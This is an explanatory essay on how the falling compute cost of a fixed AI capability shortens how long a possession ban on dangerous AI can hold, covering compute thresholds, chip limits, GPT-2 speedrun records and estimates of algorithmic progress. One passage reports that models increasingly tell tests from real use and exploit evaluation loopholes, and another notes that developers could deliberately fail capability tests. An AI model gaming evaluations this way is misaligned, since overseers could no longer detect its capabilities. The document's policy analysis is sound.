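# The falling compute cost of a fixed AI capability and how long a possession ban can hold

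## What a possession ban on an AI capability forbids, and why falling cost matters to it

A possession ban on an AI capability forbids anyone to develop or hold an AI system with that capability, whatever their purpose. Advocates want to ban capabilities they consider too dangerous for anyone to have, above all superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking. Inspectors cannot examine a capability before it exists, so the proposals enforce the ban by limiting the computing power developers may use. But the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls from year to year, because chips get cheaper and better methods need fewer computations. A level that only a few companies can reach when a ban begins may later come within reach of a small firm or a criminal group. How long a ban can hold therefore depends on how fast the cost falls and how much computing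 power someone can assemble unnoticed.

### Possession and use

A possession ban forbids anyone to have a thing, whereas a ban on use lets owners keep it and punishes what they do with it. The model for a possession ban comes from arms control. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page of the UN disarmament office, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of biological weapons. The convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain them. It does not expressly forbid use, but the states that review it have held that using such a weapon would break it anyway because, in the words of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), "use presupposes possession". The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids possession and use in separate clauses, according to the *CWC Treaty* page of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

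The same reasoning applies to AI. People who want a possession ban on superintelligence also mostly fear that nobody could control it, and a rule about use does little to prevent harm that no user intends.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. Its first article forbids parties to develop or deploy superintelligence, or seek to, "by any means". The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability no inspector could test for. A workable ban needs a *banned level*, a degree of capability that a stated test can fix. The draft lacks one, so it presumes that any unauthorised development that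 breaks its limits on computing is an attempt to build superintelligence.

### Training a model and running it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. They start with a model that can do nothing, feed it examples, and let an algorithm adjust the weights whenever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the main stage of training, called pre-training, as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A shorter stage, called post-training, then adapts the model to particular tasks.

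Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with a chip's speed. In their example, an Nvidia A100 performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, so it can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP, a trillion trillion operations, would take a single A100 about a century, so developers who want the result in weeks need thousands of chips.

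Running a finished model, called inference, means passing an input through weights that no longer change. One training run takes far more computing than one inference, although most AI computing goes to inference because popular services answer so many people, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out. Somebody who wants only a single copy for private use needs little more than enough memory to hold the weights. Scher and colleagues count 1,280 gigabytes of memory across sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so two eight-chip servers could run it even though training it took thousands of chips.

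The weights are also a file, so they are harder to control than chips. Inspectors can find, count and withhold chips, but people can easily share a trained model or an algorithm, and nobody can recall the weights once a developer publishes them. A possession ban therefore has its best chance before training finishes. Once a dangerous model exists, Scher and colleagues argue, authorities have to police the running of models as well as the training, which takes more invasive monitoring. This fallback would weaken over time. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for inference, better algorithms also reduce the computing that a highly capable model uses in operation, so a rule that identifies such models by their computing use will miss more and more of them.

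### Why the limits fall on inputs

If a ban named a capability and forbade every model that has it, a violation could be found only after the developer already possessed the capability, because the test needs a model to run on. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and they call computing power "an available proxy".

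In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish a model's performance from its capabilities. Performance is a direct technical measure, such as the model's error when it guesses the next word of a text. Capabilities are the problems the model can solve in the world, such as writing working code. Capabilities may appear abruptly even though performance improves smoothly as training grows, so a developer who has forecast a planned model's error quite accurately may still not know what it will be able to do.

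Testing afterwards may not reveal that a model has exceeded the banned level. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected.

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, using the model's design and the amount of data, and has to do so anyway when a run costs millions of dollars. The company that owns the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model. A ban can therefore set a *compute threshold*, a legal limit on the number of operations that may go into one training run.

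A threshold alone would bind only people whose chips are monitored. The proposals therefore add a *cluster limit*, a cap on how many AI chips anyone may keep together outside monitored sites, which restricts how fast they can train. The draft treaty would leave sets of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and at optimistic but realistic efficiency such a set would need about two years to reach the amount of training compute the treaty prohibits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips and developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites.

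Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with a model's error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. They would use a threshold only as a first filter to pick out the models that regulators should examine, and would base most later decisions on capability tests. A possession ban has to apply before those tests can be run, so it relies more heavily on compute than defenders of thresholds do in ordinary regulation.

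They also hold that, other things equal, a stricter rule calls for a higher threshold, so that it catches fewer harmless models. Scher and colleagues, however, attach the strictest rule to a low threshold. Their reason is that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and that setting the limit too high could be an irreversible mistake. That is a coherent position for a ban, but the limit will stop many models that were never near the banned level.

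### Two reasons the cost falls

Pilz and colleagues model the cost of training in two steps. Spending *i* buys *b* = f_h(*i*) operations, where f_h represents the price performance of hardware. Those operations produce a model with performance *p* = f_a(*b*), where f_a represents algorithmic efficiency, or how much performance a given amount of training compute yields. Together, these give *p* = f_a(f_h(*i*)), so gains in hardware and algorithms multiply. If a dollar buys twice as many operations and a better method needs half as many, the cost of training a model with the same performance falls to a quarter.

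Image recognition allows a rough check, from figures that they collected:

- In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. In 2021 it cost $5, a fall of more than 200-fold.
- The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, which makes a factor of 4 over the four years.
- The operations needed for that accuracy halved every nine months, which makes a factor of about 40.

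Multiplying the two trends together gives a predicted fall in cost of about 160-fold, close to the actual fall, most of which came from algorithms. The same paper has less evidence for language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. The image figures show how the two causes combine, but the rate itself shouldn't be applied to other kinds of model.

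In this model, falling cost lets more people afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and gives everyone more performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect. Heim and Pilz stress in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that capabilities spread even if the leading companies share nothing. In an open market, though, the leaders stay ahead and may be able to use their stronger models to build defences against the weaker ones that others can now make.

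Pilz and colleagues observe that small actors catch up where performance has a ceiling, because the leaders cannot improve further. A possession ban imposes such a ceiling on everyone who obeys it. Unless the ban also slows the fall in cost, the access effect continues, and more actors become able to reach the banned level. If somebody does so in secret, no law-abiding company will have a stronger model to counter theirs.

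Cheaper chips and better algorithms also affect a ban differently. A compute threshold counts operations, so only better algorithms can bring a forbidden training run under it. Cheaper chips let a hidden developer afford more operations. The draft treaty measures its cluster limit in units of the H100's speed, so a chip four times as fast counts as four units. An honest owner therefore can't get more computing power under the limit by upgrading, but a dishonest one is limited only by his budget and the risk of discovery.

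### When an input limit enforces the ban

Let C be the least training compute that reaches the banned level by any known method, L the legal threshold, and U the most compute that an unmonitored actor can gather for one training run. Limits on inputs enforce the ban only while

C > L and C > U.

If C falls below L, a developer can reach the banned level in a training run that the law permits. The resulting model is still illegal, but the limit on inputs does not prevent it. If C falls below U, the law may well forbid the run, but nobody can detect it. Keeping C above both L and U is necessary for the ban to hold but not sufficient, since a ban also fails if someone steals the weights of a model above the banned level or kept a copy from before the ban.

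A government can simply write L down. To judge how long the condition will hold, someone has to estimate three other quantities.

The starting cost is the value of C on the day the ban begins. It hasn't been measured for a level that no model has reached, and Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training such a level would take. For some capabilities, the starting cost may be low. Heim and Pilz mention specialised models that predict how viral proteins interact with a host, which could help a weapons maker without needing much training compute. For a capability like that, the condition might fail on the first day.

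The *catch-up rate* is the factor by which C, the least compute known to reach a fixed capability, falls in a year. A steady rate would give governments plenty of warning. Heim and Koessler expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, while Scher and colleagues worry that a single invention could match years of ordinary progress and arrive with little notice. We can't tell from an average rate which of them is right.

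The last quantity is the ceiling on unmonitored compute, U. It is the product of the number of chips, the operations each performs per second, and the number of seconds the owner can run them undetected. An owner can therefore raise U by running chips for longer as well as by buying more. Distributed training also raises it. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a training run that none could manage alone. Detection lowers U, but it is less effective against smaller sites. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors would easily find 100,000 chips in one place and probably 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

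Some proposals would lower the legal limit as C falls. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), for instance, would let an international agency reduce the permitted amount of computation to offset better algorithms. That can keep L below C as long as the agency keeps pace, but U falls only if inspectors also find more of the chips.

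## Measuring the cost of one fixed capability: reproducing GPT-2 from 2019 to 2026

Nobody can measure the catch-up rate for a capability level that no model has reached, so an estimate of how long a ban can hold has to use the rate for an older capability that developers have reached many times at falling cost. The best-documented example is the capability of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019. Programmers have since competed in public to train an equally good model at lower cost, and they publish the code, training time and test score behind each record. Their records support annual rates from about 1.5 to 6.5, so anyone who quotes a rate has to specify the capability, the type of cost and the starting date.

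### Choosing the test

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in several sizes, and the two public contests to reproduce it use different sizes and different tests. The NanoGPT speedrun, which the programmer Keller Jordan launched in 2024, targets the smallest model, with 124 million weights. The nanochat project, run by the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy, targets the largest, with about 1.6 billion.

The speedrun measures a language model by its cross-entropy loss. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability assigned to the token that actually came next. Under the speedrun's rules, which Ecosyste.ms' *NanoGPT (124M) in 3 minutes* reproduces, a model must reach a loss of 3.28 or less on about ten million tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web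 text. A loss of 3.28 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens (e^3.28 ≈ 27). Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 reached that loss in 2024, and Jordan adopted it as the target.

Karpathy chose CORE, an average of 22 tests that include sets of exam questions, as the benchmark for nanochat. GPT-2 scores 0.256525, and a new model has to score higher.

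In Pilz and colleagues' terms, the loss measures performance, while CORE comes closer to measuring capability. The loss is smooth and repeatable, but it can only compare models on the same text. When Karpathy changed nanochat's dataset in March 2026, the new losses were not comparable with the old ones. CORE scores remain comparable after such a change, but they are much noisier. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy ran the program behind that record seven times with identical settings, and the scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. The average was above GPT-2's score, but three of the seven models scored below GPT-2. To account for noise, the speedrun requires contestants to submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that their average loss meets the target.

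A ban that defined its level by a test score would face the same noise. A developer whose recipe falls slightly short on average could repeat it until one model reached the score, and that model would be as dangerous as one that reached it on the first attempt. Estimates of the least compute needed to reach the banned level should therefore count lucky runs, which makes them somewhat lower than the contests' averages suggest.

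### Choosing the cost

The cost of a training run depends on four quantities:

cost = operations × price per chip-hour ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training program achieves. Chips lose time when they wait for data or for one another.

A compute threshold counts only operations. Hours on a fixed set of chips, which both contests use for their rankings, also depend on utilisation, and dollar cost also depends on rental prices. nanochat prices a two-hour run on eight H100s at about $48, but the same operations cost about $15 on a spot instance, which is spare capacity that a cloud company sells cheaply. Comparing a 2019 list price with a 2026 spot price would therefore include a threefold saving unrelated to progress in AI.

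Both contests time only the final training run, and they exclude some of it. nanochat excludes evaluation and logging. The speedrun for a time allowed a compiler setting that took about 25 minutes of untimed preparation and saved about three seconds of timed training, until Jordan banned it.

The research behind a record costs far more than the record run. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, interviewed two prolific speedrun contributors. Their answers suggest that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 in labour. Between February 2025 and March 2026 the record fell from 3.0 minutes to 1.43, which amounts to about 74 successive 1% improvements, or about $185,000 of labour at METR's figure. This work lowered the price of one training run from $1.20 to 57 cents, at $24 an hour for eight H100s.

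METR stresses that the labour estimate is highly uncertain. The estimate also leaves out the computing that contestants used for experiments, which can be large too. Prime Intellect, an AI company that ran AI agents on a related contest, used about 14,000 chip-hours to cut the record from 2,990 training steps to 2,930.

Whether these costs count depends on who is trying to break the ban. Someone who can copy a published recipe pays only for the final run, so the contests' figures fit that case well. A group that has to discover the improvements in secret also needs researchers and chips for experiments, so its cost falls more slowly than the contests' figures do.

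### From $43,000 to about $40

OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for 168 hours. At the rental price of the time, $8 per device-hour, that comes to

32 × 168 × $8 = $43,008.

On 29 January 2026 Karpathy beat GPT-2's CORE score in 3.04 hours on eight H100s. The eight together cost about $24 an hour, so the run cost about $73. The cost had fallen by a factor of about 590 in seven years, or about 2.5 per year. Karpathy rounds the total to 600 and gives the same annual rate (quoted in Willison, 2026).

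The records kept falling over the next six weeks. The dollar figures below apply the same $24 an hour to each of nanochat's times.

| Date of run | Hours on eight H100s | Cost | Fall since 2019 | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2026 | 3.04 | $73 | 590-fold | starting point of the contest |
| 2 February | 2.91 | $70 | 620-fold | less precise, faster arithmetic |
| 5 February | 2.76 | $66 | 650-fold | more text processed per training step |
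| 3 March | 2.02 | $48 | 890-fold | different training text |
| 9 March | 1.80 | $43 | 1,000-fold | many small changes found by an AI system |

RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026), a machine-written June summary of the project, gives a later record of 1.65 hours, set on 14 March. A run of that length would cost about $40, which would raise the average fall in cost over the seven years to a factor of 2.7 a year.

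Replacing the training text with ClimbMix, an Nvidia dataset, produced more than half of the improvement in those six weeks, measured on a logarithmic scale. Karpathy had already tried three other datasets, all of which made results worse, before a user of the project reported that ClimbMix helped. Nothing in the earlier records pointed to a jump of that size. The measured training time also excludes whatever Nvidia spent on building the dataset, so part of the cost is no longer counted.

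### Where the saving came from

Only the part of this fall that came from better methods matters for a compute threshold. METR's analysis of the speedrun cites two estimates of the total fall since 2019. Parker Whitfill estimates a 707-fold fall in hours on fixed hardware, and Hans Gundlach estimates a fall of about 75-fold in cost. Gundlach's figure corresponds to a fall from $50,000, a high estimate for GPT-2, to the $672 Karpathy spent reproducing the largest GPT-2 in 2024, well before nanochat.

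That earlier fall breaks down roughly as follows:

- **Hardware: about 10-fold.** A TPU v3 device offered a peak of 420 trillion operations a second for $8 an hour. An H100 offered 1,979 trillion for about $3.44.
- **Fewer operations: about 3-fold.** Karpathy trained on some 30 billion tokens of carefully selected web text. OpenAI probably used about 100 billion, many of them repeats of the same pages.
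- **Better use of the chips: the rest.** Dividing $50,000 by 10 and then by 3 gives about $1,670, which is 2.5 times what the run cost. Starting from $43,000 instead gives 2.1.

The remainder is uncertain because any error in the other two figures changes it. One such error is taking the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second, which it reaches only with 8-bit numbers or with a shortcut that ordinary training does not use. With 16-bit numbers, the usual choice in 2024, its peak is about half that. With that correction, hardware accounts for a factor of 5 or 6, and better use of the chips for a factor of 4 or more.

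For January 2026 a more direct calculation is possible, because nanochat logs the operations. The run took 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, needed about 9 × 10^20, or 21 times as many. Peak operations per dollar, at 16 bits, had risen 6.3-fold. Utilisation had gone from about 11% to 50%, a factor of 4.5. Multiplied together, these give

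21 × 6.3 × 4.5 ≈ 590.

The factors multiply to the total by definition, so this agreement does not confirm the individual factors. OpenAI did not publish GPT-2's token count, and the true number could be three times higher or lower than assumed. If it were three times higher, fewer operations would account for a factor of about 60 and utilisation for only 1.5, while the hardware factor would not change.

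On the central estimate, the number of operations needed fell 21-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.5 a year. This is the relevant rate for a compute threshold, and it is much lower than the factor of 2.5 a year that Karpathy gives for the dollar cost. A tenfold fall takes two and a half years at Karpathy's rate and more than five at the rate for operations.

The other two factors, utilisation and hardware, still help someone who trains in secret. But a program that already runs chips at half their peak speed can at most double its utilisation, so the 4.5-fold gain since 2019 will not recur. Further gains from hardware depend on whether the ban also keeps new chips from unmonitored users.

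### The NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun gives a much faster rate of improvement. METR classified all 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over those 22 months, the time needed to reach a loss of 3.28 on eight H100s fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement, or about 6.5-fold a year.

METR sorted the records by where their main idea came from:

| Origin of the idea | Combined speed-up | Example |
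|---|---|---|
| Imported: taken directly from a paper or software library | 6.7-fold | FlexAttention, a new library function that cut the time by 30% |
| Adapted: existing work with significant changes | 3.0-fold | a pattern of shortcuts between layers, borrowed from image models |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6-fold | Muon, a new rule for adjusting the weights during training |

The three speed-ups multiply to a factor of about 31, allowing for rounding. On a logarithmic scale, imported ideas account for more than half of the progress and invented ones for about a seventh. Few of the ideas were profound, and METR attributes a factor of about 21 to contributions it rates as shallow or moderate, such as upgrading a library, changing a setting or fitting a known technique to the task. METR classified the contributions with the help of an AI model, and the boundaries between categories are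 matters of judgement, but the imported share is too large for a few doubtful cases to change the overall result.

The pace was also uneven. The first 20 records cut the time from 45 minutes to 2.99 minutes by mid-January 2025, a 15-fold gain in less than eight months. The remaining 57 cut it by a further factor of 2.1 in fourteen months, or a factor of about 1.9 a year. The record hardly moved in the first half of 2025, then fell by a fifth in three months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists the changes behind that drop, some of which saved only about a second.

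Most of the rapid early gains came from known techniques. Karpathy's 2024 program used a fairly plain design that left out years of published improvements, and contestants added them one after another. METR finds that only one of the first 20 records, the one that introduced Muon, relied on a newly invented idea, compared with a third of the later records.

Most of the gap between 6.5 a year and the rate of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year in operations since 2019, which METR reports from both Whitfill and Gundlach, comes from dividing largely the same improvement by different lengths of time. A 31-fold improvement works out to 6.5 a year over 22 months, but only 1.6 a year over the seven years since GPT-2, during which researchers worked out most of the methods.

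The difference in units matters much less. Better use of the chips can reduce hours without reducing operations, but here operations fell too. According to Ecosyste.ms, the tokens needed to reach the target had dropped from 10 billion to 0.73 billion by early 2025, a 14-fold reduction that is nearly as large as the reduction in time.

For a ban, the slower rate is the better guide to how fast C falls, where C is the least compute that reaches a given level by any known method. In May 2024, C for the smallest GPT-2 was already far below what Karpathy's program used, because better methods had been published, though nobody had yet combined them in one program. The speedrun's first months mainly show how quickly competent volunteers can combine published methods once they have a clear target.

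But a regulator would have reason to worry about that burst too. Someone who estimated C in May 2024 from the best public run of this kind would have put it more than ten times too high, and would have found out within eight months. Stopping new research would not have prevented the burst, since most of the gain came from work already published. A legal limit set just below the compute used by the most efficient known run is therefore unsafe unless people have already tried hard to reduce that compute.

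The records also don't show progress running out. METR concludes that the effort per record has stayed roughly stable since January 2025, although it had expected each improvement to take more work than the last. If the effort has been stable, the later period's rate of 1.9 a year reflects how much effort people put in, and more people would have made faster progress. The evidence for stable effort is thin, though, since it consists of two interviews and an AI model's ratings of the individual contributions, ratings that METR itself calls very speculative.

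### How far GPT-2 can stand in for a banned capability

GPT-2 is a tiny model. A training run of 10^24 FLOP is about 23,000 times larger than nanochat's run of January 2026, which produced a model that the project likens to a kindergartener in conversation. Some methods save more compute as training runs grow, and a contest between small models can't reveal those larger savings. The GPT-2 results may therefore understate how fast the cost falls for larger models.

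The speedrun's organisers concede that some of their other methods are unlikely to work at larger sizes, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network. They tested this once by enlarging the October 2024 program to 1.5 billion weights. It matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common-sense sentence completion for $233. They put the cost of Karpathy's reproduction at $576, about 2.5 times as much. At the small size, the records set the same day were 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than the starting point, so most but not all of the gain remained after a twelvefold increase in size.

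Karpathy's contest guards against this better than the speedrun does. He accepts a change only if it works for a whole range of model sizes, and he may reject one that makes the code ugly or seems too esoteric. The changes behind the 9 March record came from experiments on a model half as deep and carried over easily. Developers have since used Muon to train two much larger Chinese models, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

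Tuning to the test is harder to rule out. Contestants choose the model's size and length of training so that it barely passes, so the result may be no better than GPT-2 at anything the test leaves out. The switch to ClimbMix raises the same doubt, because the new text may teach language better in general or may just resemble the 22 tests in CORE. Measuring loss on unrelated text could help decide between these explanations, but the meaning of nanochat's own loss changed with the dataset. A regulator who measured C by a public test would have the opposite worry, that developers might acquire the capability it is meant to measure but deliberately fail the test.

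Also, no government has tried to restrict GPT-2. The speedrun's contestants could rent H100s by the hour, download the training text for free and build on each other's code within days. Their prize is public credit, but under a ban, claiming a record would mean admitting to breaking the law. This suggests that the cost of a banned capability would fall more slowly.

On the other hand, the speedrun may understate how fast the compute cost of a banned capability would fall, because there is little to gain from reproducing GPT-2. A copy has almost no commercial or military value, and the speedrun's progress since early 2025 took perhaps $185,000 of labour, less than many companies pay a single AI researcher in a year. A government or criminal group intent on obtaining a banned capability could spend a thousand times as much on reducing its compute cost, although it would not have free help from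 the speedrun's 36 contributors.

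## Estimating how fast the training cost falls for larger models

Because nobody runs a public contest to reproduce a large model with as little compute as possible, researchers have to infer how fast its training compute falls, either from the models that companies happen to release or from small experiments. Their estimates run from about 1.6-fold to about 60-fold a year. Some of that spread is noise, but the estimates also measure different things. Some follow the models trained with the least compute, others follow the most capable models, and several leave out post-training. None measures exactly how fast the least compute needed for one fixed capability would fall during a ban, which is the rate that matters for the ban.

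### Catch-up and progress at the frontier

Researchers can observe the catch-up rate directly for any test score that several models have reached, if they know how much compute each model used.

Progress at the frontier means how much better methods help the leading developers, who also buy more compute every year. The usual measure is effective compute, which is how much compute older methods would have needed to match the newest model. This figure always rests on extrapolation, because nobody has trained a network of 2012 design at the scale of a 2025 model.

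How long a ban can hold depends on catch-up, because C is the least compute needed to reach one fixed level, however capable the best model would have become in an open race. Researchers observe catch-up in an open market, where developers who follow the leader know that the capability is within reach and can often train on the leader's outputs. A hidden developer has neither advantage if nobody has reached the banned level when the ban begins. Judging by this difference alone, observed catch-up rates are more likely to be too high for a ban than too low.

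### A line through the cheapest models

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, calls the most direct method "lines on a graph". It has four steps:

1. Fix a score on some test.
2. List the models that reach it, with their release dates and estimated training compute.
3. Go through the list in order of release and keep each model that used less compute than every model before it.
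4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against date. If the line falls by 0.934 a year in base-10 logarithms, the compute needed falls by a factor of 10^0.934, or 8.6, each year.

Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft treaty, applied this method in 2025 to models released since early 2023. He measured capability by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. In his data, GPT-4 was the first model to score 20, in March 2023. Of the 51 models that scored at least 20, eight set a new low for training compute on release, the last of them in July 2025. The line through those eight falls 8.6-fold a year, the rate used in the example above, or about 150-fold in 28 months.

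Other scores give very different rates. At a score of 45, the line fell more than 300-fold in under seven months, which converts to 30,000-fold a year. The first model in that period was Grok 3, which xAI trained with an exceptional amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less. Training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. At a score of 50, two models released five weeks apart give a rate of only 2.1-fold a year.

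The median slope across Scher's twelve levels is 16-fold a year. The average slope, weighted by how much he trusted each level, is 57-fold, which he rounds to 60, but it drops to about 25 without the level at a score of 45. After taking other research into account, he estimated 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, drew similar lines for ten bands of capability. They found that the training compute needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of 10, but put the result in an appendix because they considered the method unreliable. In their example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as a trend gives a fall of 5-fold a month, or 5^12 (more than 200 million) a year.

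The method is fragile partly because errors in the compute estimates don't cancel. It keeps only the models with the lowest compute estimates, so a model whose compute is underestimated will set the line, while one whose compute is overestimated usually drops out. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave a fall of about 200-fold a year until he corrected the estimates for a few models.

### The dispute over Scher's estimate

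One critic first attributed the results to two models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had a reputation for using large amounts of compute to make up for weak methods. Scher recalculated without them. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic still held that a method whose results range from almost no progress at one level to 30,000-fold at another is too sensitive to choices that should not matter. Scher agreed that no particular number deserved confidence, but he had previously believed the rate was 3-fold a year, and the estimates for most levels were well above that.

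They also agreed that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, and that test questions leak into the training text over time. A score of 20 may therefore reflect less ability in 2025 than in 2023, which would make the cost seem to fall faster than it did.

Ho and colleagues looked for such tuning in different data. They estimated each model's capability twice, once from benchmarks on which leading companies report results and once from benchmarks those companies ignore. The first set gave scores 0.12 units higher, on a scale where the best models gain about 0.55 units a year. That difference could easily be due to chance. This suggests that tuning accounts for a modest part of the measured progress, although the comparison covers only benchmarks from 2024 onwards.

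Reasoning models raise a different difficulty because they write out long chains of working before they answer, gaining capability by using more compute when they run rather than in training. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, the company's Qwen3-30B-A3B outscored it after about 7.8 × 10^23, one-eleventh as much. But the newer model wrote about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Scher still counts this as real progress because using a model costs so little. In one study, AI systems wrote working software exploits for about $24 each. The critic replied that the running cost does matter for the hardest tasks that models can now do. Scher's argument is the stronger one for a possession ban, because someone who wants a dangerous capability once, for private use, will put up with a slow and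 wordy model.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic seldom publish their training compute, so many of their models are missing from the analysis. Neither Scher nor the critic could say how much this matters. Scher pointed out that OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. If so, the line for that level should start lower and fall less steeply. The critic expected that, on balance, the missing data make the fall look smaller than it is.

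Even so, Scher and the critic made similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model that a Chinese company released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later the least training compute needed to score 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold fall. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23, nearly a 13-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24, and added that even this would overstate real catch-up. The date has passed, but the forecasts are hard to check. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index over time, so a score of 65 on a later version would not mean the same thing. Checking the forecasts would require scores on the 2025 version and reliable compute figures for the most efficient small models of 2026.

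### Compute, date and score in one statistical model

A statistical model can use every model in a dataset instead of the few that set records, at the price of stronger assumptions. Ho and colleagues begin by putting all models and benchmarks on one scale, with the formula

score = σ(a(K − D)).

Here K is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fit used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and no data on release dates or training compute.

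They then relate capability to training compute F:

K = s ln F + b.

The slope s is how much capability rises with compute when the recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. To find s, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, since a company usually trains a family with the same methods and data. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168. With that slope fixed, they worked out b for every other model and found that among the most capable models it had risen by 0.297 a year. A better recipe lets a developer reach the same K with less compute, and the yearly factor is

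exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

Because s is in the exponent, small errors in it change the estimate a lot. If the true slope were half as steep, the estimate would be about 34 instead of 6. Using the three Llama generations separately gives 5, 4 and 20, and including statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50. The fit uses twelve models from one company.

Other reasonable choices also change the result. When they estimated s from all models instead of from families, the result fell to 2.7. That figure is probably too low, because later models have both more compute and better recipes, so the fit attributes some of the recipes' gains to compute. A plain regression of capability on compute and date gave 20, with a 95% interval from 7 to 40.

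The 6-fold figure tracks the most capable models, but C depends on the most efficient ones. For those, Ho and colleagues found a faster fall of about 9-fold a year, with a range from 3 to 40. The 9-fold figure deserves more attention than it gets in estimates of how long a ban would last, even though it has the same weaknesses as the 6-fold figure.

The best-known estimate comes from an older paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted a formula to language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance fell about 3-fold a year. The draft treaty uses that rate. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because the data end before reasoning models appeared and the method leaves out post-training. The method also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given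 date. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill showed that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Whitfill's own later estimate, with Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, was also 3-fold a year.

A simpler comparison gives a similar answer. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b in 2025 with about as much compute as GPT-3 in 2020, and the newer model scores far higher on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Anson Ho infers from how MMLU scores rose with compute among other GPT models that the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of between 2 and 5 a year.

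### Retraining old and new methods side by side

Experiments avoid the problem of missing data. The researcher trains an old design and a new one at several compute budgets, plots each design's error against compute, and measures how much less compute the new one needs to reach the same error. This assumes that the designs are typical of their time, that both were tuned equally carefully, and that results from small models carry over to large ones.

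In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account in this way for the 22,000-fold saving in training compute that the 2024 study had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They compared the Transformer, the design behind GPT and almost every later language model, with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. They also tested smaller changes, including new ways to encode word positions and new rules for adjusting the weights.

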